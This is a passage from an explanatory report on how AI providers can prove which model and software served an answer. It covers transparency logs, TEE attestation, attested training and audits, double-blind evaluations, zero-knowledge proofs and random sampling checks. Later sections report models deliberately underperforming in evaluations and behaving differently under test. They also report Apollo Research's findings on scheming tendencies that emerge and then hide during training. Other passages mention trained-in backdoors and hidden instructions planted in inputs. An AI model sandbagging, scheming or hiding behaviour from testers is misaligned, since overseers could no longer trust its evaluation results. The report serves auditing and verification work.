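| Meta, Private Processing | Hashes of programs, models, prompts, revocation lists and machine identities, in a log run by Cloudflare | Programs, for eligible researchers | Yes |
| Tinfoil | Measurement of each release, in Sigstore; hash of each machine's attestation, in certificate logs | All source code; reproducible machine image | Yes, for releases |
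| Google, Private AI Compute | NCC Group reviewed a "T-Log" system | Neither source nor binaries, according to *OpenPcc* | Further attestation was on the roadmap at launch |
| TikTok, Private Verifiable Compute | No log described | Source code | No log described |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | No log in the announcement | Nothing in the announcement | Not described |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs | A design guide, with no service to log | The guide | Not applicable |

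### The case against closed systems

One of the two main complaints *OpenPcc* (2026) makes about the large companies' systems is that outsiders can't rebuild their software. Researchers can use Apple's published builds to confirm what is running, but they can't reproduce those builds from source. For Google's and Anthropic's designs, they have nothing to examine.

The other complaint is that Apple both runs the service and makes the chip that signs its attestations. An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. If Brightwater rents machines with Intel processors, it would need Intel's help, or a flaw in Intel's chip, to forge an attestation. With Apple, a user relies on the same company for the promise and for the evidence that it is being kept. *OpenPcc* makes the same point about Google, although its comparison table gives Google full marks for separating the two roles.

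Apple's move to Google Cloud partly addresses this objection, though Apple doesn't present it as a reply. For any component there that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. For requests that run on Apple's own chips, it still depends on Apple alone.

To show that an open system is practical, the paper presents a prototype with published code that runs on ordinary Intel and NVIDIA hardware. In tests with a small model across a range of workloads, the prototype increased the wait for the first word of an answer by a median of about 7 per cent. One weakness is that its client accepts processors with outdated security firmware. The paper calls the prototype the first open system of its kind, but its survey leaves out Tinfoil, which publishes its source and a reproducible image. The criticism is therefore fair for the largest providers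 but not for the whole field, and Tinfoil's example weakens the argument that a commercial service has to keep its serving software secret.

### Releases, machines and answers

These systems log at different levels of detail, and the level determines what somebody can prove afterwards.

Apple, Meta and Tinfoil all log each software release. If Brightwater did the same, the clinic could list every program that might have handled its notes on a given day. The log wouldn't show which of them did, or whether a particular machine was running. Expiry dates like Meta's would shorten the list. Logging each release is enough to deter a secret build, and it keeps the log small enough for outsiders to read in full.

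Tinfoil also leaves a record of **each machine's attestation** in existing web certificate logs. When a machine starts, it creates new keys and obtains an attestation that covers them. It then requests a web certificate that includes a hash of the attestation among its domain names. The certificate authority logs the certificate, which leaves a dated trace of every start. An auditor who has the full attestation can match it to the hash and show that it existed by that date. The hash alone doesn't reveal the measurement, though, and Tinfoil offers no supported tool for reconstructing the check from the logs.

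Apple's hardware ledger and Meta's list of authorised machines record which machines belong to the fleet, but not what each one loaded on a particular day. Users can see some of that evidence privately. Dittmar and colleagues note that people can use their own devices to review transparency records about the software in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and Meta provides transparency reports inside WhatsApp.

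Neither level ties a particular answer to a particular program. For that, the service has to produce evidence for **each answer**. Brightwater's server could give the clinic a signed receipt with every summary:

$$\text{receipt} = \text{Sign}_{k}\big(H(\text{prompt}) \,\|\, H(\text{answer}) \,\|\, m \,\|\, t\big)$$

Here $m$ is the measurement, $t$ is the time, and $k$ is a signing key that the server created inside the TEE and the attestation covers. If a doctor later disputes a summary, the clinic can show the text, the receipt and the attestation, and Brightwater can't plausibly claim the text came from somewhere else. Logging a hash of the receipt would add independent evidence of its date without revealing the notes, but would require one log entry per answer.

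Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, works out a fuller version for public agencies that use a language model to help score funding proposals. An agency wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please them. A rejected applicant wants evidence that the agency applied the declared rules to the proposal as submitted. Bicakci's solution is to have the agency sign a list of hashes for the approved model, rules, instructions and software, and put it in a transparency log before the evaluations start. For each proposal, the system then assembles this record inside a TEE and signs it:

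$$\text{record} = \big(H(\text{file}),\; H(\text{cleaned file}),\; H(\text{input}),\; H(\text{evaluation}),\; \text{evaluation},\; m,\; a,\; t\big)$$

The file is what the applicant sent. Software produces the cleaned file by removing hidden text and other places where an applicant might hide instructions to the model. The input is everything the model read, including the scoring rules. As in the receipt, $m$ is the measurement, $t$ is the time, and $a$ is the attestation. Here the time comes from an outside timestamping authority. The signed record goes into an append-only log.

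If an applicant suspects that an official lowered the score after the model produced it, an auditor can hash the evaluation the agency has on file and compare the result with the hash in the record, check the signature, and compare the measurement with the approved list. The auditor could also use the record to detect a switch to a different model or set of rules. Bicakci is explicit that the record would not show that the score was fair.

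The scheme has some gaps. The cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the auditor has to repeat it to be sure nobody removed a strong paragraph along with the hidden text. Bicakci also acknowledges a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own list of approved versions, and would prefer an independent body to maintain it. The record reaches the log only after leaving the TEE, so an agency could evaluate a proposal twice and log only the result it preferred, a threat the paper doesn't list. The audit would confirm that the logged evaluation was genuine but miss the discarded one.

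### A common format

Each of these systems has its own format for evidence, so an auditor has to learn to check each one separately. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a specification intended to fix this. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, contributed it after developing it with Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the chipmakers AMD and Intel.

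TRACE defines a single signed record, backed by hardware attestation, of the environment a program ran in, the software itself, the policies in force, the classification of the data and the tools used. The first version focuses on AI agents, whose tool use matters because an agent might send a customer's file to an outside service. TRACE builds on existing standards, including SCITT, the general design for logging signed statements, and partly provides the agreed wording that SCITT lacks.

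The record moves with the workload between clouds, so a business customer could demand it from any supplier. The announcement doesn't mention a duty to publish the records or a client that refuses service without one, and such a client is what makes Apple's log effective. Apple, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of developers either, so it isn't clear that the format will reach the services most people use.

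## What could be logged about how a model was trained and tested?

Apple, Meta and Tinfoil log the software that serves a model, but not the model's training data or safety test results. A provider that wanted to log how a model was trained and tested would probably start with the identity of the finished model file, because that is the easiest part to record.

### Signing the finished file

Meiklejohn and colleagues, who proposed logging signatures for downloadable models, also built a tool for it. Suppose Brightwater releases a model for anyone to download:

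1. Its software hashes the model. For speed, it cuts large files into one-gigabyte pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the list of results.
2. An employee logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the employee's identity to a new signing key.
3. The software signs the hash and sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's log, which returns an inclusion proof.
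4. Brightwater publishes the signature, certificate and proof alongside the model. It no longer needs the key.

On a large server, the whole process took 1.5 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 32 minutes for the one with 405 billion, whose files fill 2.3 terabytes. Hashing took nearly all of that time. Processing time is therefore no great obstacle, but publishers' habits might be. Fewer than 2 per cent of models on Hugging Face used its existing signing option, which required publishers to look after their own keys.

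A valid signature shows that somebody with Brightwater's identity published exactly this file, but it doesn't show how Brightwater made it. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a publisher also log a commitment to its training data, a value that fixes the dataset now so that outsiders can check claims about it later. Brightwater could then prove to a newspaper that a certain article was or wasn't in the dataset, without revealing anything else in it. An ordinary log can't give a short proof of absence, so this requires a different data structure.

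But the proof covers only the dataset Brightwater committed to. If Brightwater trained on the newspaper's archive but left it out of the commitment, the proof of absence would still be valid but misleading.

### Recording each step of training

One way to close that gap is to produce the record during training, with software that Brightwater can't quietly alter. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system of this kind, developed at Intel Labs. Say Brightwater rents machines from a cloud company to adapt a model to medical letters. It cleans the letters, trains on them and tests the result, and each stage goes like this:

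1. A program called the attestation client hashes everything that enters the stage, such as the dataset, the starting weights and the settings.
2. The stage runs inside a TEE while the client records changes to the data, weights and settings.
3. The client hashes everything that comes out, including any checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).
4. It signs a record of the stage with a key created inside the TEE, and includes the hash of the record for each input.
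5. It sends the record to a log built on Sigstore's, which accepts only records with valid signatures and attestation measurements.

In simplified form, the record of stage $i$ is

$$\text{record}_i = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{inputs}),\; H(\text{outputs}),\; \text{settings},\; m,\; H(\text{record}_{i-1})\big)$$

where $k$ is the key and $m$ is the measurement of the software. An auditor can start from the finished weights and work backwards. If somebody altered the letters between cleaning and training, the output hash in one record won't match the input hash in the next. If somebody skipped a stage that the auditor expected, its record will be missing from the chain.

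Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on two small jobs, fine-tuning the language model BERT and a model that sorts search results. In these tests, which they call preliminary, it added less than 8 per cent to training time. Large models train on many GPUs at once, but the prototype's attestations came from Intel processors. The paper describes GPU attestation as a remaining difficulty and support for distributed training as future work. The paper also assumes that whoever runs the log is honest.

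*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has the training platform itself record the training, without a TEE. Customers upload a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model using a fixed procedure, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a "bill of materials" listing them. Customers must be prevented from running arbitrary code on the platform because they could use it to falsify the record.

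Producing the record took under 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. The prototype's main drawback is how much it restricts developers. It handles only classification and regression tasks in one software framework, TensorFlow, so a large developer that writes its own training software could hardly use it. The platform signs every record with a single key, and a public log is left to future work. A customer's client would therefore have to trust the platform's operator, much as Atlas's users trust Intel.

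### Why a record of training isn't proof of it

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, dispute the idea that recording a model's origins on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. A blockchain is another kind of record that resists tampering, and their objections apply just as well to a transparency log:

- The log holds what somebody gave it. Brightwater could log nine datasets and leave out a tenth.
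- Even a complete list of the data doesn't determine how the model behaves, because the training procedure and the computing environment matter too.
- Even somebody with the data, the code and the machines usually can't repeat the training and get the same weights, because training involves random variation.
- Even somebody with the weights has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into the model.

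Attested training, as in Atlas, partly answers the complaint about missing data. If the measured program reads only files that it has hashed, Brightwater can't secretly add a tenth dataset during that stage. Allen and colleagues themselves accept that training inside trusted hardware can produce evidence of who contributed data and how the model was trained, though they warn of high overheads for jobs that move a lot of data.

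Brightwater could still start with weights it had already trained elsewhere on the tenth dataset. The chain of records would then begin with a file of unknown origin, which an auditor would notice only by tracing the whole chain back to its start. Bad data is harder to deal with, and Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass their checks.

The complaint about random variation applies to both random numbers and rounding. Training uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the data, and Brightwater can make those repeatable by logging the "seed" that generates them. Rounding is harder to deal with because the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. GPUs split long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition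 can vary from run to run. The differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each training step uses the result of the one before.

Brightwater could also fix the order of the sums, though this usually slows training somewhat. An auditor who reran the training on the same hardware and software should then get the same weights, and therefore the same hash. Allen and colleagues say that random variation makes such a check infeasible "even in principle". That seems too strong to me as a general claim, since companies could train models in a way that avoids this variation, even though they usually don't.

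Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so a practical auditor would settle for spot checks. Brightwater logs the hash of a checkpoint at regular intervals. The auditor then picks some intervals at random, reruns each from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the next hash. If a fraction $f$ of the intervals are false and the auditor reruns $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

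$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If 100 of 1,000 intervals are false, an auditor who reruns 20 has about an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one interval is false, the chance falls to 2 per cent, and a single interval might be enough to plant a backdoor. The auditor also needs the data. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that earlier schemes, in which the developer hands over a transcript of the training, require giving the verifier the entire dataset. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to share it, but nobody has yet made them practical for training large models.

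These methods can show, with varying confidence, that Brightwater trained the model the way the company said it did. They don't show how the model will behave, so someone has to test it to find out.

### Tying a test score to the model that answers

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for tying a test score to the model that summarises the clinic's notes. It has three stages:

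1. **Preparation.** This stage is optional, for models too big for the TEE that will run the test. The provider sends its encrypted model to a TEE, which compresses it by storing each weight in fewer bits. The TEE publishes an attestation linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
2. **Audit.** The provider and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh TEE. The provider then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions and code. The TEE runs the test and releases a single score, $R$, with an attestation that binds it to the hashes of the model and the test. Both go into a transparency log.
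3. **Use.** Another TEE fetches these attestations from the log. When the provider loads a model, the TEE hashes it and stops if the hash doesn't match. The clinic sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with an attestation covering the model, the prompt, the answer and $R$.

The protocol hides the questions from the provider and the weights from the auditor. Its weak point is that it lets a provider serve the full model when only the compressed version has been audited. The two are different files and may behave differently.

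The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are TEEs on ordinary processors without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and compared the enclave with unprotected machines:

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct answers in a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
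| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, model at 16 bits per weight | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary, unprotected processor ($2.61) and about 48 times as much as a GPU ($0.12). The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio of the unprotected processor's cost to the GPU's.

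Most of that gap comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version on GPUs with confidential computing might bring the overhead down to about five times. The overhead was much lower in a later test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, reported in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). Turning on confidential computing made GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, 6.7 per cent slower on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Tinfoil has an interest in this result, since the test ran on its platform and it published the account.

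The overhead rose to 33.4 per cent when the testers added tools for examining the model's internal activity, which can reveal problems that its answers don't. Normally the GPU replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token. The tools don't work with such a recording, so the CPU has to send the GPU instructions one at a time, over a link that confidential computing encrypts. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could keep the recording for most of the model.

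### A test that neither side could copy

In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test one of its closed models in this way. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators previously had to either show the company their questions or ask for the model's weights, which companies rarely hand over. Questions shown to a company may end up in its training data, even by accident, and this would make later scores less meaningful.

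The pilot involved two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that AVERI, a think tank, wants to get auditing started through pilots like this one without becoming the regular auditor.

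*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which both sides check the attestation of a TEE that includes an NVIDIA H100 GPU, upload their encrypted material and approve the code before it runs. The code itself contains trade secrets, so each side may black out parts of its own. AVERI can still approve code that it can't fully read, because the blacked-out parts may call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.

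According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried the software in 2024 with GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public dataset. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had secrets to protect.

The test fell short of the design in some respects. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that some of Google's proprietary code remained, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also can't independently reproduce the operating system that ran in the TEE. Google's own services sign and verify the attestation, so the evidence depends partly on the company being tested, which also owns the machines.

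AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The pilot is good evidence that a company and an evaluator can protect their secrets from each other, but it gave the public nothing it could use to hold Google to account. AVERI could still publicly log a hash of the report, which would let a regulator confirm later that nobody had rewritten it.

### Tang's proposal to reveal the model later

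The day after Google's announcement, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a fuller public record. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, starts from the fact that customers can't tell whether the model behind a product name today is the one they used yesterday, or the one the company tested. Tang suggests three steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash of each deployed version as part of the model's name, and runs the model deterministically, so that the same input always produces the same output.
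2. It runs the tests for its safety report inside a TEE and makes a permanent record of the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and the attestation.
3. It puts an exact copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to when the copy will become public, for example once public models already surpass it on every risk being tracked.

The hash in the name would not by itself prove which model was running, because a provider could print one hash and serve another model. Deterministic output makes that riskier for the provider. A customer could save some prompts and answers, and after the release anyone could run the same prompts through the published weights. Different answers would suggest that the provider had served another model. People could also rerun the safety tests and compare the transcripts.

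Of these proposals, only this one would eventually let outsiders examine a closed model without anybody's permission. But by the time the weights are public, the model may be obsolete and the harm long past. Under the example condition, somebody also has to decide when public models have surpassed the old one on every risk, and a provider that didn't want to release its model could dispute the comparison. Tang doesn't say who would decide, or who would hold the copy. For the period before the weights are released, Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

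### What is a logged score worth?

Brightwater's 98 per cent refusal rate could be the best of forty runs, even if the hashes match and the attestation is valid. A model that really refuses 97 per cent of dangerous requests has about a one in nine chance of scoring 98 per cent or better on a random sample of 500. Over forty tests with fresh samples, it is almost certain to do so at least once.

Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one developer tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the best scorer. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta. A double-blind test helps here because the evaluator holds the questions and knows how many times it has run them.

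The score also depends on what marks the answers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that another language model often marks them. A log entry should therefore also include that model's hash, or Brightwater could improve its score by switching to a more lenient marker.

A log entry containing only a model's benchmark grade would omit important warnings about how to interpret it. MLCommons warns that results from the first version of AILuminate vary considerably from models' actual behaviour, partly because its prompts are a small selection from endless possibilities and partly because automatic marking is noisy. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* adds that a good grade means a model presents as no riskier than a reference group of models, within the scope of the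 test, not that it is free of risk.

A matching hash shows that the weights are the same, but a model with the same weights can behave differently when it detects a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Their protocol could confirm which model had underperformed, but not that it did so deliberately.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argues that testing only the finished model can miss it. As MINT Research summarises the argument, a tendency to scheme may appear partway through training and then become hidden before release. Apollo compared two checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, after some further fine-tuning for the experiment. In one scenario that involved breaking a promise, the later checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40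 per cent for the earlier one. Apollo wants outside assessors to examine checkpoints, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. Logged checkpoint hashes, like those in Atlas, would help them confirm that the developer had handed over the original files.

Users can also provide evidence after release. If Brightwater's model gives the clinic a dangerous answer, the attestation from the last stage of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol links that answer to the audited model and its score. The clinic could take the answer and its attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

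## Can mathematical proofs or statistical checks replace hardware attestations?

Anyone who relies on a hardware attestation trusts the chip maker. Mathematical proofs and statistical checks avoid this dependence. With a mathematical proof, Brightwater shows by calculation alone that a particular answer came from a particular model. The log would hold a commitment to the model's weights and perhaps a hash of each proof. With a statistical check, Brightwater makes a sealed record of every answer, and an auditor opens a few records at random. The log would hold the commitment to the model, a hash of each batch of records, and the auditor's results.

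Both methods need Brightwater's cooperation. It would be simpler if customers could tell from the answers alone which model they were using.

### What the answers give away

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether customers can do this. They didn't catch any real provider cheating. Instead they took open models, swapped in cheaper versions themselves, mostly copies compressed to 8 bits per weight, and tried the tests available to an outsider:

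- **Writing style.** They trained classifiers to tell the original model's text from the compressed model's. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than a coin toss.
- **Asking the model.** Models could name their family and developer but not reliably their size or compression, and a hidden instruction could make them give a false name.
- **Comparing many answers.** A statistical test compared a service's answers with those of a trusted copy. When one answer in five came from the compressed model, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider.
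- **Benchmarks.** Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8. A provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

Checking for identical outputs also failed. With random sampling switched off, none of 100 prompts produced the same text from commercial services and the researchers' own copies of the models, probably because of rounding and software differences.

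Cruder swaps are easier to spot. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier told different models apart about 98 per cent of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80 per cent of the time. The best evidence short of special hardware was the probability the model assigned to each word. But a provider can withhold those probabilities, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison, which rules out closed models.

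Cai and colleagues concluded that TEEs were the most robust option, if providers would adopt them. On an NVIDIA H100 handling 64 requests at once, a TEE slowed a small model's output by 3 per cent and increased the wait for the first word by 16 per cent.

### Proving where an answer came from

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require special hardware. In the Brightwater example it would work like this:

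1. Brightwater logs a commitment to its weights.
2. The clinic sends a prompt, and the model answers.
3. Brightwater computes a proof that the committed weights, given this prompt, produce this answer.
4. The clinic's software checks the proof against the logged commitment, the prompt and the answer. It never sees the weights.

The log ensures that the clinic and the law firm check against the same commitment. The clinic can also keep the proof and show it to a regulator years later.

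Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that many provers therefore rely on a method called sumcheck, which lets somebody check a huge sum without adding it up. A sum of four numbers is enough to show the idea. Say Brightwater has committed to 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The function

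$$f(x,y) = 3 + 2y - x + 3xy$$

takes those four values when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

1. Brightwater sends the line $g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1) = 8 + x$. The clinic checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 17$.
2. The clinic picks a random number, say 4, and computes $g(4) = 12$. Brightwater sends $h(y) = f(4,y) = -1 + 14y$, and the clinic checks that $h(0) + h(1) = 12$.
3. The clinic picks another random number, say 2, and computes $h(2) = 27$. Brightwater must now show, using its commitment, that $f(4,2)$ really is 27.

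If Brightwater had claimed 18, it would have had to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value at the clinic's random point. Brightwater would then have to defend that wrong value in the next round, and the check against the commitment in the last step would expose it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms needs about 30 rounds. Real systems work modulo a prime and usually take the random numbers from a hash function, so the clinic doesn't have to take part. For operations that aren't sums, they use tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

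### How far proofs are from ordinary speed

In 2025 a general-purpose system, *ZKTorch* (2025), needed 44 minutes to prove an inference by Llama-2-7B. Specialised systems are much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a prover of that name from the company MoonMath and compares it with two others, zkLLM and Anthropic's FlashProve:

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
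|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token | By default, one token following a text of 1,024 | 223 seconds for a batch of 24 | About 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens, including a 16-token answer | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |

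The times aren't directly comparable, because the proofs cover different things and ran on different chips. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of words that most services use, or whether the provider has cut an answer short. Sable checks both, but someone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could work out the model's weights. So it suits open models, but Brightwater couldn't safely use it for a closed one.

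Xia and colleagues at Shenzhen University say proving is still several orders of magnitude slower than the computation itself, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value and uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. Solberg reports a smaller gap for Sable on Qwen2.5. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer version of the model, and about 90 times as long as a well-tuned 8-bit service. At rental prices, the 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents. That might be acceptable for a disputed medical summary, but it is too much to spend on every chatbot reply.

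Rounding is an obstacle as well as speed, because a proof needs one exact answer and GPU rounding varies from run to run. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version to customers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original at 86 per cent of positions. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Brightwater would still have to repeat its safety tests on the whole-number version.

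These proofs also don't keep prompts private. Brightwater runs the model on an ordinary machine, so it can read everything the clinic sends. MiniMax's link scanner could have copied links from prompts even if MiniMax had issued a valid proof for every answer. A proof of inference can replace an attestation as evidence of which model answered, but it can't support a promise of zero data retention.

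### Proofs about training and tests

Training is harder to prove because the proof has to cover every step. Kaizen, one of the earlier systems compared in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), took 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Fine-tuning is easier to prove because most of the weights stay fixed, but a system cited by Xia and colleagues still took two to four minutes to prove each step on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

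Allen and colleagues describe a design called ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. After training, auditors could ask questions about either, and the provider could prove that its answers are correct. Liang and colleagues put the time required at 328 seconds per training step for a model with 3.5 million weights, which is far smaller than any commercial language model.

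Their own system leaves training out, although its title promises a proof of training. It proves a test score:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model.
2. Brightwater commits to its weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to Brightwater.
4. Brightwater proves the score that the committed model gets on those texts.

Because of this order, Brightwater can't tune the model to the test or run forty tests and publish the best result. But Brightwater does see the texts, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. In the double-blind pilot with Google DeepMind, by contrast, the questions stayed hidden. The score is also narrower than a refusal rate. In its basic form, it measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as a refusal, not what the model would write by itself.

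Liang and colleagues estimate that an audit would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model and a text of 512 tokens. They added up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic inputs, so a complete audit may take longer.

### Checking a random sample

A provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money has to do it often for the saving to matter. An auditor can therefore check a small sample. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, build on this idea. They take up the problem that Cai and colleagues studied but object to relying on TEEs for all traffic, because only certain NVIDIA GPUs support them and providers with other chips would face a costly redesign. Their scheme works as follows:

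1. Brightwater publishes a hash of a reference model, which calculates at full precision.
2. Its everyday server is less precise. For each request, the server records the scores that the model gave to possible next words, and returns a hash of this record with the answer.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. When an answer arrives, the auditor reveals who it is and demands a proof.
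4. Brightwater runs the request through the reference model, making it follow the same choice of words, and measures how far the recorded scores are from the reference scores. It proves that it measured them correctly.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many of the distances are large.

Rounding makes an honest server's scores differ slightly from the reference, so the check measures the distance between them instead of requiring an exact match. In tests with Llama-3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.017 per cent of steps for an honest server, 1.7 per cent for an 8-bit copy and 11 per cent for a much smaller model.

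The formula for spot checks on training, $1-(1-f)^k$, applies here too, with $f$ as the share of false answers and $k$ as the number of checks. With 1 per cent cheating and 300 checks, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

This assumes that a check always detects a false answer. In the experiments, one check detected a smaller model 42 to 99 per cent of the time but an 8-bit copy only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of the time. If a check detects a false answer with probability $d$, the formula becomes $1-(1-fd)^k$. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests. At 10 per cent, with $d$ at 1 per cent, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider. If the provider cheated on 1 per cent of requests, the auditor would need about 30,000, which is still few for a service that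 handles billions of requests a day.

The scheme also depends on Brightwater being unable to recognise the auditor before it answers. If it can, perhaps from the account or the style of the questions, it will give the auditor the real model and everybody else the cheap one. Random checks are also poor at finding a targeted fraud. If Brightwater gives the cheap model only to the law firm, and the firm sends one in every million requests, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of including one of the firm's requests. The law firm would need the right to demand proofs for its own requests.

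Keeping the records slowed the server by 1 per cent or less. But the prototype still relied on the chip maker, because Guo and colleagues produced its proofs by running the reference model inside an Intel TEE. This took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer took on a GPU. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the TEE in their design, but they didn't build that version.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

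Other researchers check random samples of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a random selection of a model's layers, and reports a single run on a 70-billion-weight Llama model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids full proofs. The provider commits to its weights and to every intermediate value. The checker picks a random output value, recalculates it from the values that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and repeats the process until it reaches the prompt.

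This check takes the provider milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. Anchuri and colleagues found that it reliably exposed models that behave very differently from the promised one. All the forgery methods they tried failed, but they could not prove that the check would stop a provider from inventing convincing intermediate values. The check also reveals some of the model's weights.

A third party can check an open model's output by rerunning the model. With *TOPLOC*, the provider returns a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a checker with the same model compares it with the result from its own run. In the reported tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. It therefore detects the 8-bit copies that Cai and colleagues' text tests missed, but the checker needs the weights, so outsiders can't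 use it to resolve disputes about closed models.

### Choosing among the kinds of evidence

Only an attestation can give Brightwater's clinic evidence of what the receiving software can do with its notes before it sends them. If the clinic mainly wants to know which model wrote a summary, a proof is stronger evidence, and random audits need far less computation. Brightwater could combine these methods by serving the model from a TEE and generating proofs for a random sample of answers. The proofs could then expose a substituted model even if someone had forged the attestations.

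| Evidence | Whom or what must one trust? | What does it show? | Cost to the provider | What stays secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the code | Which program handles the prompt | About 3 to 7 per cent of speed in tests on GPUs | The weights, and the prompt even from the provider |
| Mathematical proof of inference | The mathematics and the proof software | That this answer came from the committed weights | Tens to thousands of times the cost of the answer | The weights, if the proof is zero-knowledge; the provider sees the prompt |
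| Random audits of sealed records | The auditor, and in the prototype Intel | That frequent cheating is unlikely | Up to 1 per cent of speed, plus a slow proof for each audited answer | The weights; the provider sees the prompt |
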